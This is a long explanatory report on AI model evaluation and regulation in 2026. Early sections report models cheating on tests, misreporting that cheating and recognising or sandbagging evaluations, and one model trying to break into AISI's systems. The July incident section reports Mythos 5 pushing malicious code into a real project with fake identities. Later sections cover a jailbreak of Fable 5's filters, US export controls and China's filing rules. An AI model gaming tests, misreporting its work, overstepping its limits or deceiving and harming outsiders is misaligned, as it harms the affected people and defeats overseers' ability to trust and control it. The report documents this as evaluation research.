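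A low score can also hide a dangerous ability. AISI once mistakenly set up a task that no model could solve. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, although AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A scoring program that only checked for the flag would have recorded only that the model failed the task.

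Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable as evidence. They often broke a rule without writing anything about it, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

To catch models that cheat on tests, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) read the records of runs by hand before publishing a capability result. As far as the institute knows, undetected cheating has not raised its published scores. This checking takes time. In 2026 AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to investigate. Evaluators can also remove loopholes and state the rules more clearly, which at least makes it easier to tell a misunderstanding from a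 violation. AISI would prefer developers to train models not to cheat, but it notes that people reported this behaviour more than a year earlier and that training it away may be hard.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave better during the test than it would afterwards. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

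Test environments contain many clues about who is running the test. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who the human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Models already sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes results harder to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at AISI on whether models would attack people outside a cyber test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models, but its reasoning also mentioned more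 often that somebody might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended. Models that wrote this generally did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how far better training explains the improvement in newer models. Users should benefit from better training too, but any improvement that comes from recognising tests may disappear in ordinary use.

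Sandbagging is harder to study, because a model that holds back can produce the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the ability. Researchers can test a detection method on models whose hidden abilities somebody already knows. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published a trial of ten such methods, run as a game in which some people concealed an ability and others looked for it. A model's written reasoning may reveal that it is holding back, but the results on cheating suggest that an evaluator shouldn't rule out sandbagging just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

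Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Some models also say this in real use, so the statement does not show that they would behave properly outside a test. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised a test is much weaker evidence, since the model may be responding to the test.

### Best and worst performance

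A test of dangerous ability and a test of reliability need different statistics, because one success may be enough for an attacker, while a company that uses the model for its own work may need every attempt to succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten further attempts, and about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding in all ten.

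Most published scores give the average success rate on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this average can hide. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

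The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure, which required all 16 answers to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

Independent errors would have produced an even larger drop. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time if its errors were independent. It did much better because it tended to fail on the same questions each time. An evaluator can find such faults by repeating the test, but only if the test includes the version of the question that triggers them. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four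 versions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these percentages do not predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, but they answered each one once and were not held to the 16-answer standard.

A system's safety in use depends on consistency, because a single failure can harm someone who relies on it, however many times it worked before. Suppose a claim for housing benefit depends on ten answers from the council's chatbot, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 82%, so nearly one claimant in five would get at least one wrong answer. Similarly, if someone sends 50 harmful requests to a filter that blocks 98% of such requests, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through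 is about 64%. Real attackers can improve those odds by learning from each refusal.

More computing improves consistency on some kinds of questions but barely on others. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures. Of all wrong answers, 73% came from errors of visual perception. A council that let residents send photographs of their payslips would therefore need to test how the system reads them separately, with repeated attempts and several versions of each picture. The researchers also kept 432 of their questions private to prevent leaks.

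### The July 2026 incident

AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

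In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm, but it admits that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance did more than any technical barrier to stop them.

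AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from their test environment. As usual in its cyber capability tests, AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The public does not get the models in this form, so the rate of 9 runs in 43 doesn't predict how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. A separate fault is that the runs were not entirely independent, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

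AISI gave several reasons for the incident. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

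In October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the model's behaviour. Mythos 5's reasoning had described the people it was targeting as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues examined whether this was an honest mistake. They recreated the situation without internet access and added facts to the summary the model was working from. These facts indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

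The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the model kept finding poor justifications for continuing its task. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. An evaluator who only interviews a model about its conduct could therefore wrongly predict what it will do during a long task. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is limited because an operator would normally put a prohibition in the model's instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary of earlier work.

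AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI said it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them, and could now resume most of its work. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

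The new controls may make some tests less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look up information online, so a model that fails on a closed network might succeed with an open connection. AISI says it wants to keep tests as realistic as it safely can, and now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

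## The American order of June 2026 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of AI models that are unusually good at hacking. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The government could already test models before release under CAISI's agreements with developers, and the export directive showed that it could also force a model off the market.

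### What the order provides

The part of the order on new models, as printed in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a test and a procedure for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no numerical threshold. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot work out alone whether its model is covered, so it begins by asking the government. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

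Early access matters because a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. A bank that has the model a month before criminals do can fix its systems in time. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that should get these tools where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

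If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September and uses the full 30 days, the partners can have it on 1 October. The order sets no date for public release, because the 30 days run only up to the partners' access. It also has no rule for what happens if the testers find something serious on the last day or haven't finished. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently go ahead against the government's advice, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

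Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on new models shall be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because the clause limits only what that section authorises, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. A further provision states that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law without breaching the text, and a developer could not sue based on the clause alone.

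The benchmark measures only cyber capability. It does not test whether a model helps with biological weapons, gives reliable answers or treats people fairly. The council's housing chatbot would not be a covered model even if it misinformed many families, because it cannot hack. The order does not mention training data. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about it, but the order doesn't require anyone to ask.

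It is also unclear whether the agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The order relies on existing budgets.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which was for the public, had strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending software. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the American government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range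 of harmful tasks.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the letter took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by shutting out everyone.

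The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A jailbreak can therefore get past a filter and still obtain only answers to these probably harmless requests, not the help that would make the model dangerous. Anthropic says that Amazon's method did only this. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. But Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested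 both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if this account is right, the department acted because of a weakness in safeguards that its own testers had rated highly.

The episode showed that there was no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would get a mixed score. According to Anthropic's evidence, it offered no ability that weaker models lacked. But Anthropic first described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and others could easily discover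 a method that simple.

Access to the models returned in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June a further letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

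In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. It also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help with the testing, and computing power. The last letter cites Anthropic's undertakings to report security risks and to cooperate on the release of future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company fails to meet these obligations or circumstances change. The threat of a new letter therefore also applies to Anthropic's next models.

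### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a domestic company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure such models had adequate safeguards.

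OpenAI agreed, and began the limited launch on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, did about as well as Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench hacking tasks while producing about a third as much text. In tests involving the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but never built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level in its safety policy. It accepted the government's request as a short-term step but objected to making limited launches the default, because the limits kept the model from defenders as well as attackers.

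CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public got the model two days later. A White House official disputed that wording, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases are entirely up to the companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

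Neither company could check its model against the order's threshold, because the agencies had until 1 August to set it. In June the government was making decisions about particular models before it had finished the rules.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

The White House said that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start to use the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 3 August). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right called for its publication (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

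Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. A large company that knows the rules can plan its safeguards and launch dates around them, while a small one may not learn that it needs another month until its model is nearly ready.

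Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's case. The suit is about access to records, so a victory would not stop the reviews.

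The government first answered with 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In a status report on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of document. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

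Even so, the government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from 24 May, which the government identifies as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The first message was sent more than five weeks before the date on the framework, which confirms that officials were clearing partners before they had settled the procedure.

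The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. A list of banks and utilities testing a powerful hacking tool could help an attacker choose targets, and developers could train on the benchmark's questions if they were published. The government's reasons seem weaker for keeping companies and the public from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or how a developer can contest it. If the seven pages contain both secrets and rules, the government could in principle black out the secrets, but it says that no part can be separated and released. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

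### Is the scheme a licence in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, makes the most detailed argument that the government now in effect licenses powerful models. Conner argues that it decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No act of Congress set this up, and no published rule limits it. An administration could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but without published criteria or a list of partners, outsiders could not tell if something similar had happened.

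The White House replies that taking part is voluntary. Whether it is depends on what would happen to a company that refused. Conner thinks OpenAI learned the answer from the June directive, when it saw the government force a competitor's models off the market. The timing supports this view, but Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut its models off. The directive may have made refusal less attractive without being the reason OpenAI agreed.

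The suspicion of favouritism follows an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic had tried in its Pentagon contract to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, and allies of the administration denied any connection between the dispute and the export directive.

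The treatment of OpenAI partly supports that denial, because within two weeks the government had also restricted OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, over a similar capability. But OpenAI received a request about a model it had not yet launched, while Anthropic received an order, with penalties, about one it had already sold to the public. Commerce also did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could do everything in the Amazon report. The charge of favouritism is hard to prove or dismiss while the threshold is classified. A published threshold would show whether the government treats similar models alike.

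Others see the order as a reasonable response to a real danger. AISI had found in April that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had advertised its product as a kind of weapon and could hardly complain when a government believed it. Those who hold this view think a wait of a few weeks is worthwhile if it lets hospitals and banks repair their systems first. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 fits the argument well, since it delayed public access by 13 days while selected partners used the model.

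The June directive fits it less well. It took the models away from defenders as well as attackers, and Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected. It also sorted users by nationality, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The nationality rule makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, and the letter did rely on a regulation about them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks a standard way to evaluate such risks and has no proportionate remedies, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. A proportionate remedy might have been to give Anthropic a few days to block the technique while Fable stayed available, since a better filter eventually resolved the matter.

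The order says that advanced AI brings new national security considerations and that the government refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Officials defend voluntary testing as a way to address security without such regulation. In Anthropic's case, the letters give the risk of "diversion" as the reason for first restricting the models and then releasing them. Diversion means that a product reaches a user or purpose that endangers the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

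Others want a stronger scheme with the force of law. The Brennan Center urges Congress to set testing standards and notes that lawmakers could fund an independent authority to test, and potentially license, advanced models. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Critics distrust this position. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of promoting fear to get regulation that suits it. Anthropic's position is close to that of Conner, who would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the law required disclosure and gave the company access to a court. Several of the administration's strongest critics therefore accept that a government should sometimes be able to stop a release, but they object to it having that power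 without public rules.

### What export law allows

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

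Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability provides some factual basis for concern about those services. But the regulation concerns only listed countries, and the letter also applied to civilians from other countries, such as Canada.

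A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Under American law, showing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users never receive any technology, because they send a question and get an answer while the model's weights and source code stay on computers they cannot inspect. The department's own guidance supports this view. Under three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software is not an export, and under a 2016 rule, merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

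The department could answer that a user can extract something close to the technology by distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from the finished program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet the regulations explicitly exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of difficult reconstruction does not bring finished programs under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring a chatbot under it.

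The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is less sceptical and calls the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Harvard essay discusses his suggestion that the model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled product. The answers clearly do reach the user, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any product that their answers would help to make.

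The department's position is stronger when a company distributes a model's weights, because the recipient then has the technology itself. But export regulations exempt software that has already been widely published, so the government would probably have to act before a developer posted the weights.

Another limit of export law is that it restricts access by foreigners but not by Americans. The June letter ended access for Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified its users' nationality could comply with the same letter by cutting off its foreign customers and staff, and continue to serve the American public. The department would need some other law to prevent this, and the executive order cannot supply one because it disclaims any power to require a licence.

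The government has other powers, but they are also limited. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, covers many kinds of transaction, and sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the act bars the president from regulating "informational materials", which might include a model or its answers. Within export law, Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a general control that states which technical abilities trigger it. Every developer could then tell whether the rule applied to it, but the question about remote access would remain.

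A court may not settle any of this soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. A week later the department withdrew the licence requirement, which may leave the judge with little to decide. Companies also have reasons not to sue. Anthropic complied at once, negotiated, and was able to offer its models again in less time than most lawsuits take.

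### Model weights and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and especially its power to require permission beforehand. If publishing a model's weights is speech, a law requiring approval before publication would face a much harder test in court than a law about aircraft parts.

The nearest precedents are challenges to the licences the government required in the 1990s for exporting encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

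It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to weights. Programmers can read source code to learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody can read weights this way, so they seem more like a machine than an essay. However, researchers publish weights so that others can study, criticise and modify them, and a model's main use is to produce text. Even if weights are speech, the government could still restrict them for a strong enough reason, such as preventing attacks on hospitals and power grids. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the rule was narrow, had clear standards and allowed quick court review. A secret threshold would be hard to defend on those points.

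The June directive raised a different form of the question, because Anthropic had not published Fable's weights. The Legion lawsuit argues that the model and its answers are informational materials. The Harvard essay describes the legal exceptions for such materials and for published software as ways of writing First Amendment values into the rules. A court could therefore rule for a developer or its customers under these exceptions without deciding whether weights are speech.

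### Bills before Congress

Congress could settle much of the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of products already under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now, although legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency arguably already has. The bill would make another letter like the one in June easier to defend, but it would not create a test that a model has to pass before release.

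The Congressional Research Service describes two other proposals that do deal with testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. As its title suggests, it addresses discrimination, so it is more relevant than the executive order to the gap in the council chatbot's training data. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft, would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models.

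Conner also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with restrictions on dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with others, would require companies to build in a way to shut their systems down. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the act and compares the danger it addresses to science fiction. A shutdown mechanism would help once a hosted model was already causing harm, but it would not help decide whether to release the model, and it could not shut down copies running on other people's computers.

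Within a week of the directive, members of the House wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about its new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Several senators later wrote to the administration about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute had just lost and regained its early access at Washington's request.

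## China's security assessment of training data and services

China examines training data more directly than Britain or the United States does. Before a company offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public, it has to sample the model's training data, test the model's answers against a list of 31 risks, and send the results to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials then test the service themselves. The list begins with political content, such as anything that harms the national image, and also includes discrimination, copyright and privacy.

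### Which services must file

The legal basis is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, a set of interim measures on generative AI that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops or uses such a system without offering it to the public is exempt.

A service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rule generally applies to every generative AI product open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise. In the spring of 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Some industry insiders thought the rule could also cover products meant only for businesses.

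A company that trains its own model needs a full filing with the national regulator, while one that calls an already filed model through a programming interface only has to register with its local office. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy's guide, puts the dividing line at fine-tuning. A developer building the housing chatbot for a Chinese city could probably register if it gave a filed model written instructions, but would probably need a full filing if it retrained the model on the city's old case files.

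Foreign companies go through the same regulator. Apple Intelligence won approval in July 2026, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's Chinese partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The approval apparently did not cover iPads and Macs, since Apple registered again for them (AppleInsider, 2026, *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China*).

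Companies typically also complete an older "algorithm filing", introduced in 2022, which Bit Wise's sources considered largely a formality. The original rules for recommendation algorithms allowed a company to file up to ten working days after launch. The generative AI filing comes before launch and is much harder to pass.

### What companies submit and who tests

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains how the filing works in Guangdong province. The company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office and carries out its own assessment. It then submits the form with the assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. A company that only has to register can leave out the assessment report.

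The company also provides test accounts, some with its additional content filters on and some with them off, so testers can see what the model produces alone and what the public would get. AISI has to ask developers for both kinds of account.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the office is not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. The national regulator then does its own review and technical evaluation. If the service passes, the company gets a filing number. Otherwise, it has to file again.

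Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that a filing takes three to six months and a registration takes two to three. AISI's deepest tests, by comparison, take several weeks. The Chinese procedure requires far more paperwork, and applicants probably spend some of the time on repeated attempts.

Bit Wise found no official account of what the officials' tests contain, although everyone interviewed expected content control to be the priority. Some lawyers said the regulator had outsourced testing to organisations they did not identify. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or just forwarded documents. The Guangzhou guide settles this question for Guangdong, but practice may differ in other provinces.

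### Checking the training data

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the detailed requirements for the company's own assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and its English translation is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The T in its number means that the standard is recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

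The standard replaced most of the detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The main thresholds are below. All sample sizes are minimums.

| Check | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content in a data source | At most 5%, before and after collection | Same |
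| Training data sampled by hand | 4,000 items from the whole corpus, 96% acceptable | 4,000 items of each data type, 96% acceptable |
| Training data sampled by software | 10% of the whole corpus, 98% acceptable | 10% of each data type, 98% acceptable |
| Personal information in the corpus | Consent required, no sample size | 4,000 items, all with consent or another legal basis |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, 90% acceptable | Same |
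| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions, at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions, at most 5% refused | Same |

Before collecting anything, the company samples each source, which may be a website, a data supplier or an existing dataset. It rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning that the content involves any of 29 of the 31 risks. After collection, the company samples the data again and applies the same limit. This second check can catch a website that has changed or an unrepresentative first sample, but the standard sets no minimum size for either sample. A forum where 4% of posts are illegal or unhealthy passes both checks, and the company must then filter its posts before training.

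The company also has to keep records of where the data came from. It needs a licence for open-source data, and a contract and evidence of quality for data it buys. It may not collect web pages whose owners have prohibited automated crawling. If it trains on its users' conversations, it should have a record of their permission and must give them an easy way to opt out, for example within four clicks. An assessor samples these records, including those for at least 1,000 items the company collected itself, and the company fails this check if even one record is missing.

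The rule on personal information is just as strict. The company needs each person's consent, and separate consent for sensitive information, unless another legal ground applies. Assessors search at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus, and a single item without consent or another legal ground is a failure. If one item in a thousand contained a phone number without permission, assessors could expect to find about four. A developer that trains on much of the web would struggle to pass honestly.

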